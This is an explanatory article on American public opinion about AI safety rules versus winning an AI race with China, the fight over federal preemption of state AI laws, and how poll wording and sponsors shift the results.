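# Public Opinion on AI Safety and Competition with China, and Its Effect on Legislators

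## The race argument and the dispute over who regulates AI

Since about 2017, American politicians and technology companies have described artificial intelligence as a race between the United States and China. Race framing is the general habit of presenting AI policy as a contest between countries that one side will win. The race argument is the more specific claim that strict safety rules would slow American developers, let China take the lead, and harm American security.

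The race argument has mattered most in the dispute over whether Congress or the states should regulate AI. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, but several states have passed their own. Opponents of the state laws want Congress to override them, arguing partly that this would help the United States beat China. In polls, voters say they are worried about AI and want it regulated. Legislators therefore face pressure from many constituents that conflicts with pressure from much of the industry and, since 2025, the president.

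### The argument and the people who make it

President Donald Trump made the race argument in a December 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win it, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He complained that fifty sets of state rules are harder to comply with than one, especially for start-ups. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned in prepared remarks that a Chinese victory could bring "an order built on surveillance and coercion" (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*).

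On this view, a testing requirement that would make sense if every country adopted it can still be a mistake if it binds only the side that is ahead. The smaller the lead, the shorter the delay that would matter. Proponents can point to Stanford University's annual AI Index. Citing the index, Futurism (2026) reported that the American lead was slipping and that China now led the world in AI research publications.

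*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, traces American fears of Chinese AI to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon used these fears to seek public money and oppose regulation. That year Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to match it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website saying that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests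 of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer is not neutral, because its main funder is a foundation that also pays for work on catastrophic risks, but most of the statements it collects are public.

Both recent administrations accepted the premise of the race argument but adopted different policies in response. Joe Biden relied mainly on export controls, which legally limited sales abroad of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. At home, he required AI companies to report basic safety information. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, warned in October 2024 that the country risked "squandering our hard-earned lead" if its security agencies were slow to adopt AI. The German broadcaster DW reported that Sullivan also presented the plan as a way to manage AI's risks.

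Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong new model, and David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, took it as proof that Biden had "hamstrung" American firms without asking whether China would do the same. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, lists "red tape and onerous regulation" first among the things to remove. Yet Sacks also favoured selling American chips abroad, including to China, on the theory that America wins when the world runs on its technology. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD also asked for more chip exports, along with more infrastructure, according to The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, by contrast, cites the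 same rivalry to argue for tighter controls on chip exports.

Democrats in Congress talk this way too. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has said that a country that trails China in AI "will fall behind everywhere", from the economy to the military. So readers can infer little about a legislator's views on safety rules or chips from a promise to beat China.

### Three replies

Some critics accept that there is a race but deny that safety rules would make America lose it. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in late 2025, Scott Alexander estimated that testing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) costs about $25 million, or about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train OpenAI's next flagship. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would raise the figure to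 perhaps 1 percent, and he allowed another 1 percent for a later round of rules. If America has ten times China's computing power, rules on that scale would cut its advantage to about 9.8 times, whereas selling advanced chips to China could cut it to about two times. Alexander noted that Sacks opposed safety rules and worked to loosen chip controls.

The estimate depends on the cost of the training run, since the same tests would be ten times as large a share of a run that cost a tenth as much. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* raises a deeper objection, that compliance does its damage by slowing an organisation down, which a budget does not show. Facebook's legal department is about 2,000 people out of 80,000, or 2.5 percent of staff, and the blogger thinks it slows the business by far more than that. Neither writer measured the slowdown.

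They are also partly talking about different laws. Alexander concedes that Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, which puts duties on schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI, could do real harm to American adoption. That act is the only state law Trump singled out in his order. A reader could accept the race argument against Colorado's act but reject it against a law requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan.

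Other critics reject the idea of an AI race. Transformer reports that China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the race has no finish line because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had one four months later. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge, which are hard to copy.

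Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI good enough to improve itself pulls away from every rival, is a difficult case for Arbel and Tokson. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to limit it, but anyone who expects otherwise has reason to care about a lead of a few months. The Strange Loop Canon post rightly notes that the Chinese government has often redirected money very quickly, so its present indifference to AGI may not last.

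Some argue that racing itself raises the danger, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more, while companies under pressure cut back on testing or have an excuse to. Arbel and Tokson quote the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Vice President JD Vance has made the standard argument against an American pause, that it could leave the country "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Much of the disagreement is about whether China would slow down too. Few advocates of a pause want America to stop alone, and the race argument has little force against a treaty that binds both sides, provided each could verify the other's compliance.

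### Preemption and the federal fight

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from making or enforcing their own AI rules, whether or not it replaces them with federal ones. Supporters say a single national standard keeps companies competitive by sparing them from having to follow different rules in each state. Opponents answer that states act while Congress stalls. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objects that preemption makes federal standards a maximum rather than a minimum.

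Because a president cannot repeal state laws by order, Trump put pressure on the states indirectly in December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the commerce secretary to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but leave child-safety laws in place.

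Trump's order of 11 December 2025 followed two failed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws. In July the Senate removed the moratorium, a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing those laws, from a budget bill, and later that year Republican leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), written for a family-policy institute that opposes preemption, presents the order as Trump's response to these defeats. On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override for three years state laws on the development of AI models, but not laws on their use, and would put federal safety duties on the largest developers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September a post by the AI researcher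 Jacob Coxon, accusing the leading labs of neglecting a growing risk of catastrophe, set off what Mehlman (2026), in *Six-Chart Sunday*, called "bipartisan demands for action". Within days Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all backed a slower pace, Trump replied "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards, a request reported in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). On 3 November Democrats won both chambers, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 in the House, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026).

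Those numbers are well short of the two-thirds Congress needs to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to keep any new law light-touch.

### Four accounts of what moves a legislator

One explanation for how members of Congress vote on preemption is that they want to keep their seats, so they follow opinion at home. How closely they follow it should depend on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues when they choose a candidate. In *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think that Trump's position will hurt him, but they also cite a ranking that put AI 22nd among voters' concerns that September. At that level of salience, a member could ignore opinion on AI without expecting to lose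 their seat.

According to the donor explanation, legislators pay attention to the people who fund campaigns. A super PAC may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It can still influence a legislator through fear of its advertisements alone.

Or members may defer to the Pentagon and the intelligence services, whose officials hold secret information about AI and China that most legislators cannot check. The last explanation is that party leaders decide, since they control which bills reach a vote and can punish members who defect. A president with a loyal following can also punish defectors, by backing a challenger in a primary.

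Often the four agree, and then a vote reveals nothing about its cause. When they disagree, each implies a different pattern.

| Account | Votes should vary with | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Opinion in the state or district, most of all in close races | Members vote alike although their voters differ |
| Donors | Industry money received or feared | Members vote alike whatever money they face |
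| Security agencies | Briefings and official warnings, across both parties | Members hear a clear warning and side with companies or the president |
| Party leaders | Party, with members switching when the leader switches | Many members defy their own leader |

Signs of such a disagreement appeared in September 2026. Susan Collins, a Republican senator in a tight race in Maine, spoke of balancing AI's promise with its risks while Trump was dismissing the alarm as a conspiracy. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, went further, saying "we must slow down development of AI". This is what the voters' account predicts. But the heads of the biggest labs had just called for a slowdown, so Rogers was also agreeing with much of the industry, and a campaign statement commits a politician to less than a vote does.

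Political scientists distinguish congruence from responsiveness. Congruence is agreement between a legislator's position and the majority view of their constituents. Responsiveness is a change in a legislator's position caused by a difference or change in constituents' views.

Suppose two members of the same party, Adams and Brown, both vote for an AI safety bill that their party leaders want. The bill has the support of 70 percent of voters in Adams's district and 30 percent in Brown's. Adams is congruent with her voters because her vote matches the majority's opinion, and Brown is not. But neither is responsive, because they vote the same way despite the 40-point difference in opinion between their districts. Adams would have voted yes even if she had represented Brown's district, so anyone who looked only at her vote would wrongly conclude that she was following public opinion.

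Legislators can also respond to public opinion while usually voting against the majority in their districts. Suppose ten safety bills come up, and each has 55 percent support in one district, 65 percent in another and 75 percent in a third. If the three members vote for one, two and three of the bills respectively because of those differences in opinion, they are responsive, but each is voting against the district's majority on at least seven of the ten bills.

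The distinction matters a good deal for AI. Toscano and Stone found that majorities of both Trump and Harris voters favored holding AI companies liable for harm to children. When nearly every district leans the same way, a vote for regulation will match local opinion whether it resulted from a party whip, a donor or the member's own convictions. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs districts whose voters differ, opinion that shifts while leaders' positions stay the same, or legislators who receive different information at random.

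## Polls that ask voters to weigh safety against leading China

Most Americans tell pollsters they want their country to lead the world in AI, and most also say they want safety rules for it. Those two answers conflict only if the rules would make America lose its lead, as supporters of the race argument claim. To learn which goal people would give up, pollsters ask trade-off questions, which make respondents choose between two goals, such as stricter safety rules and faster development. Results have ranged from about nine to one for safety to an even split, depending largely on what pollsters said the country might lose.

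### Leadership on its own

In March and April 2025, the research institute RAND asked 2,000 American adults to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it was that the United States "be the world leader in AI development and use". RAND reported in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) that 37 percent answered 10 and 72 percent answered 6 or more. Another 13 percent answered 5, and about 15 percent answered below 5. When asked how concerned they would be if China led, 38 percent answered 10 and 72 percent answered 6 or more. RAND interpreted these results as "a resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest America must win.

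The ratings don't support quite that strong a conclusion. Respondents could give 10 to American leadership and 10 to everything else on the questionnaire, because rating one item highly didn't require rating another lower. Many people also gave different ratings to the importance of American leadership and to their worry about China leading. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between the two answers, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. People who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership, even after the researchers allowed for sex, education and age, but they worried no more than others about China leading. RAND's explanation is that some people want America to lead because they find the technology promising, while worry about a Chinese lead comes from attitudes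 to China in general.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used worded answer options instead of the numbers RAND had used, and its headline figure is much lower. In the survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, 43 percent called it extremely or very important that the United States be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important. The surveys broadly agree once the "somewhat" group is included, which brings Pew's total to 77 percent. RAND's figure was 72 percent, and 79 percent told Gallup in 2025 that it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries.

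Only people who call leadership extremely or very important seem likely to accept much of a sacrifice for it, and they are older and more Republican than the country. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners gave one of those answers, against 34 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The age gap was wider, at 56 percent of people aged 65 and over against 26 percent of those under 30. More of those younger adults (36 percent) said that leading mattered little or not at all. Leadership mattered more to men than to women (50 percent against 36) and more to graduates than to non-graduates (50 against 39).

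AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly under half said it of competing with China, the lowest share for any of the six goals in their article. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly, but large majorities of both parties gave human control a high rating.

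AP-NORC's respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. The same is true of a poll commissioned in early 2026 by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others who want limits on AI. Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that more people in that poll backed AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The result doesn't show which goal people who support both would choose if the two conflicted.

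### Who voters think is ahead

Few Americans believe the United States leads China in AI, although politicians who make the race argument usually talk about protecting an American lead. When Pew Research Center asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States, 36 percent said China, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and 33 percent were unsure. Pew swapped the order of the first two answers for some respondents, so answer order doesn't explain China's three-to-one margin. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the United States was ahead (17 percent to 9 percent), but both groups more often named China (30 percent of Republicans and 43 percent of Democrats).

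Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think America is behind and less likely to think that leading matters much. This fits poorly with the expectation that news of Chinese progress will make voters more competitive. Some Democrats may think the race is already lost, or that being second has done no visible harm, but the surveys didn't cover their reasons.

People's beliefs about who leads are also shaky. In the same month as Pew's survey, the London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States. Futurism reported that 51 percent of American respondents named the United States, 24 percent named China and 25 percent didn't know. Those figures add up to 100, so the poll seems not to have offered "about equal" as an answer, an option Pew included. But even if everyone who chose that option in Pew's survey had picked the United States,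 its share would have reached only 30 percent. Gallup's 2025 survey was closer to Pew's, with 12 percent saying the United States was moving ahead of other countries, 22 percent falling behind and 34 percent keeping pace, while 32 percent were unsure. With a third of the public unsure and the other answers varying this much between surveys, legislators shouldn't rely heavily on any one of these numbers.

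Public First found that clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries thought China was winning the AI race, including in American allies such as Britain, Canada and France, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. People mostly trusted AI from their own country first, then from Japan, with the United States just behind. Just over a third of all respondents named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than named geopolitical rivalry, according to GZERO Media (2026). *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) used a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries and found that majorities in every country supported an independent authority to regulate generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), from about 60 percent in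 Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain. In the same data, demand for strict workplace rules fell sharply when respondents heard that AI would also create new jobs.

### Choosing between safety and speed

American voters choose safety by the widest margins when the only stated drawback is slower development. In 2025 Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, on a survey of adults. It asked whether the government should "maintain" its rules on safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent chose the rules, 9 percent chose speed and 11 percent were unsure. Among Democrats, 88 percent chose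 the rules, compared with 79 percent of both Republicans and independents.

Some of those respondents surely had China in mind, since 85 percent agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way. But Gallup asked them to weigh safety against pace, so they could choose safety without accepting a Chinese lead. Gallup also didn't say which rules it meant. The word "maintain" suggests existing rules, and keeping those probably sounds less drastic than passing new ones.

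Quinnipiac University got a similar result when it interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, while warnings from AI researchers were widely covered in the news. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 percent were opposed. In a separate question, 69 percent agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, noted that it was unclear how respondents ranked the two goals.

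Other pollsters have mentioned rivals as a reason to move fast without saying that caution would put America behind. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024. TIME reported that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". But the institute described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters who worried about China had a national security reason to choose either answer.

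In December 2025, Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file and mostly interviewed by phone. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that eight in ten favoured careful development to manage potential risks to the country, while two in ten favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities of every group favoured careful development. Men, Republicans, conservatives and voters over 65 were more likely than others to favour rapid advancement, which is consistent with Pew's findings on which groups rated leadership highly.

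The Fox poll told respondents one benefit of each option and no drawbacks, so someone could choose careful development while assuming that America would stay ahead anyway. The result shows that merely mentioning China doesn't scare most voters away from caution, which matters because people who make the race argument often do no more than mention China. It is weaker evidence about voters who believe that caution would give China the lead.

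### Choosing between safety and the lead

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz 2026) describes two surveys of registered voters by the polling firm Change Research that come closer to testing the race argument. In the first, of 2,299 people from 23 to 28 March 2025, a majority overall and within each party preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally. In the second, of 2,702 people from 3 to 7 April 2026, a majority chose stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it.

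Republican support seems to have been weaker in the second survey, falling from a majority to a plurality. There are two obvious explanations, which the surveys can't separate. The second survey weighed safety against a Chinese lead, a worse outcome than the lost competitiveness in the first, and in the year between the surveys Trump, Ted Cruz and David Sacks all argued that the US had to win the AI race with China.

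A survey by RMG Research for Napolitan News Service found a much smaller margin among voters as a whole. The firm asked 1,000 registered voters on 9 and 10 March 2026 whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported that 43 percent thought limited regulation riskier, 33 percent thought strict regulation riskier and 23 percent were not sure. Compared with Gallup's result the year before, the share on the safety side was 37 points lower, the share on the other side was 24 points higher and the undecided share was twice as large.

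In the RMG survey, 48 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats were worried about limited regulation. With 1,000 respondents split by party, a six-point gap could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the parties were about equally worried. Even equal concern is surprising, given how much more Republicans care about American leadership.

Politico's polling suggests a division among Republicans that their average doesn't show. In May 2026, Politico asked whether people would rather ensure that AI was safe and well regulated, even if China then developed it faster, or develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement ("Make America Great Again") were evenly split, with 42 percent choosing each option. Among his other voters, 54 percent chose safety. These figures come from Politico's *Job losses,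 China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda*.

Despite the tie among MAGA voters, only 13 percent of all Trump voters thought the federal government should stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Dean Ball, who was the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan when he worked at the White House, told Politico that Republican voters "are not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". MAGA voters were divided over how much ground they would risk losing to China for the sake of rules. Republican legislators who depend on these voters can't tell from a 42–42 split which side to take, so they have room to follow the president, a donor or their own judgement.

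MAGA voters were also the most likely to say that Trump's administration had done enough to ensure that America led the world in AI. Some 55 percent said so, compared with 43 percent of his other voters and 26 percent of Kamala Harris voters. Trust in Trump may explain both answers. If he says that speed is needed to beat China, people who trust him have a reason to agree, apart from their views on AI.

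The table below organizes these polls by what respondents stood to lose if they chose safety. It also includes a later Politico poll, from September 2026.

| Poll | Respondents | Possible loss from choosing safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | US adults, 2025 | Slower development | 80% safety, 9% speed |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,202 adults, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% for standards, 9% against |
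| AI Policy Institute (TIME) | 1,040 Americans, June 2024 | None stated; the other option is being first | 75% careful in each party |
| Fox News (Balara) | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | None stated; the other option is staying ahead of China | About 80% careful, 20% fast |
| Change Research (Swartz) | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Potentially the lead over China | Majority for stricter rules |
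| RMG Research (Napolitan News Service) | 1,000 registered voters, March 2026 | China might become world leader | 43% see light rules as riskier, 33% strict rules |
| Politico | Trump voters, May 2026 | China develops faster | MAGA voters 42–42; 54% of other Trump voters for safety |
| Politico (Goddard) | More than 2,000 adults, September 2026 | Potentially falling behind | Split |

### Why Politico's September poll came out closer

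Politico's September poll is the most difficult of these for advocates of safety rules, because its respondents were divided despite their fear of AI. Some 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico as reporting that they were still "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize the American lead.

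Politico's use of the word "acceptable" probably affected its results. Gallup and Quinnipiac asked people whether they supported rules or standards, which sound good, with slower progress as a possible side effect. Politico asked whether they would accept slowing down and falling behind, which both sound bad, to avoid a danger. A voter could think safety standards are sensible and still reject slowing down or falling behind.

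China can't be the whole explanation, because the Change Research poll in April also mentioned a Chinese lead and still found a majority for stricter rules. Voters may hope to have both stricter rules and a lead over China, whereas a slowdown gives up speed by definition. Another question in Politico's September poll supports this. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported that 48 percent of respondents agreed that AI was now advanced enough to pause its development altogether. Among Harris voters, 58 percent wanted to pause and 28 percent wanted to continue for the sake of AI's potential benefits, while Trump voters split 44 to 40. Trump's supporters were therefore almost evenly divided over a pause even when the argument for continuing was about benefits and didn't mention a rival.

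Trump voters split even though most of them saw the danger. In the same poll, 60 percent of them thought there was at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Harris voters. The parties differ more over what to give up because of the danger than over whether AI is dangerous. Trump may have contributed to that difference. Politico published the poll in mid-September, just after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for a slowdown and as Trump was rejecting the idea. By then, some respondents may have been choosing between the president and his critics as much as between safety and speed.

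General concern about AI was high in both parties that autumn. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 percent of adults held that view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reported on an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter government regulation. In the same poll, 57 percent of registered voters thought the Trump administration was taking AI's risks too lightly.

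### How voters can want both

Many of the same people want both AI safety and a lead over China. In RAND's survey, 72 percent of respondents rated American leadership at 6 or more, and 78 percent gave the same rating to monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems. Since the two shares add up to 150 percent, at least half of respondents must have rated both goals that highly. By the same arithmetic, at least 59 percent of Gallup's respondents both thought it important for America to be ahead and chose to keep the safety rules. That is about three-quarters of everyone who wanted America ahead, and at most about one in nine of that group chose speed instead.

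Swartz draws the same conclusion from Change Research's surveys, that voters hold both priorities and that most pick safety when they have to choose. But a forced choice shows only which goal a person prefers, not how strongly. Suppose a hundred voters rate safety 9 out of 10 and leadership 8, and another hundred rate safety 9 and leadership 2. All of them would choose safety. If a politician then convinced them that the race with China was more urgent than they had thought, and each raised their rating of leadership by two points, the first group would switch to leadership and the second would still choose safety.

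The drop from 80 percent in Gallup's poll to 43 percent in RMG's would make sense if many Americans, like the first group, had a real but slight preference for safety. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, reached a similar conclusion after the White House published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in 2022. It found that 66 percent of Americans, with almost no difference between the parties, preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. It also concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership could soften that support, though rapid development remained a minority position. But the Gallup and RMG polls differed in many ways besides the mention of China, so only a survey that gives different wordings to randomly chosen groups can show how much of the drop comes from the threat itself.

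Many respondents may also doubt that they have to choose. Someone who agrees with Scott Alexander that safety tests cost AI companies very little can easily choose safety "even if it means falling behind", because they don't expect it to. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, rejected the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it" and couldn't see why it meant America had to be less humane.

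Others may want America to lead while working with allies or sharing control of AI. Gallup asked how America should develop AI, and 42 percent preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, while 14 percent preferred working independently. Even among Republicans, only 19 percent wanted America to work independently. RAND asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", but among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. Sargent and colleagues also found that people who rated American leadership as more important were more likely to favour a multinational partnership, as opposed to giving no preference.

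In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage in AI to prevent any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and aggressive testing. Only 23 percent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The institute favours caution and wrote the question, so the 50 percent may overstate support for the first option.

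## How question wording and sponsors change the answers

Polls seem to disagree most on whether Congress should override state AI laws. In November 2025, one sponsor announced that 75 percent of voters wanted a single national AI policy. In June 2026, another announced that only 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. Both results can be true because the two sponsors gave respondents different answers to choose from.

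### A national policy and a ban on state rules

The 75 percent comes from TechNet (2025), a network of technology chief executives that wants one national policy. It hired the polling firm Morning Consult, which questioned 1,978 registered voters online from 22 to 24 November. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), respondents had to choose, "even if neither is exactly right", between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", and couldn't answer "don't know".

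The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. In its *AI Toplines* (2026), 16 percent chose "States should not be allowed to regulate AI" and 20 percent wanted states to set their own rules. Half chose a middle option that let states regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation". The other 14 percent weren't sure.

Either side can claim that middle half. A voter who wants states to act until Congress does would probably pick one national policy over fifty, and would also refuse to bar the states from acting today. Adding the half to the 16 percent and leaving out the unsure gives 66 of the remaining 86 points, or 77 percent, for an arrangement that leads to federal law, which is close to TechNet's 75 percent. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the poll, instead added the half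 to the 20 percent and reported that 70 percent wanted states to keep some authority.

TechNet never asked whether Congress should stop states from regulating. Its closest item was the statement that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents", and 70 percent agreed. So even in TechNet's poll, many supporters of a national policy may have expected state laws to remain in force.

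The lack of a "don't know" option also matters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a February and March 2026 survey of 1,330 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. Asked who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52 percent said the federal government, 15 percent said state governments and 33 percent weren't sure. Among those who gave an answer, 78 percent chose the federal government. A poll that required the unsure third to choose could easily have produced TechNet's headline from the same opinions.

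TechNet asked respondents about a national policy twice. In between, they read that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills and that fragmented laws might hurt start-ups and help China. Support rose from 71 percent to 75 percent. The first result wasn't a neutral baseline, because the question followed three others about foreign rivals and competitiveness, but the choice of options clearly affected the answers more than the later arguments did.

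### Sponsors who oppose preemption

Demand Progress, a group that was pressing Democratic leaders to fight preemption, polled 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November, as TechNet's poll was closing. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) includes the question TechNet left out. Of those polled, 34 percent wanted a single national standard that states couldn't add to, and 53 percent wanted a minimum federal standard that states could add to.

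That question is unusually useful because it separates two groups that TechNet had combined. But the sponsor asked it after several questions that described preemption as a Republican plan, and had told Democrats that the plan came mainly from Donald Trump. Only 1,529 people answered it. Republicans were 22 points more likely than Democrats to choose the single standard. On an earlier question, before any mention of party, they had been 11 points more likely to say that states shouldn't make their own AI laws. TechNet's party gap was four points. The party labels may have widened the divide, but the questions also differed, so the size of that effect is unknown.

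The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, polled with YouGov that same month on adding to "a military spending bill" a provision that would "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Its *Poll* found 57 percent opposed, 19 percent in favour and 24 percent unsure. People who merely dislike unrelated clauses in military bills would also have said no. But two months later the institute asked a question that didn't mention the military bill, and Toscano and Stone reported that 62 percent thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and homes. They defend their wording as neutral, partly because several respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry, but those complaints are better evidence of how much some people dislike AI than of neutral wording.

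Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online and led 77 organisations in opposing the ten-year moratorium in May 2025. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) describes a survey of 1,022 voters by Echelon Insights. Of those surveyed, 59 percent opposed the moratorium, but 81 percent agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The gap was larger among Republicans, of whom 50 percent opposed the moratorium and 78 percent agreed with the slogan. A campaigner could quote either 59 or 81 percent as the overall level of opposition.

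Across these polls, support for barring states from regulating AI runs from 16 to 35 percent. All the sponsors either oppose preemption or want stricter AI rules, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. But a poll would need to be very slanted to hide a majority.

Sponsors also choose which results to announce and sometimes describe them inaccurately. TechNet's summary says 68 percent agreed that state and local authorities "should not set security standards", but the question was about "national security standards", which few people would want local authorities to set. The Institute for Family Studies claimed that majorities "across parties" rejected preemption, though only 43 percent of Trump voters opposed it. Demand Progress' *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet* announced that 79 percent of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to oppose preemption. But Demand Progress'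 own results document lists the question as one for people who identified as Democrats, so the figure can't describe independents in general.

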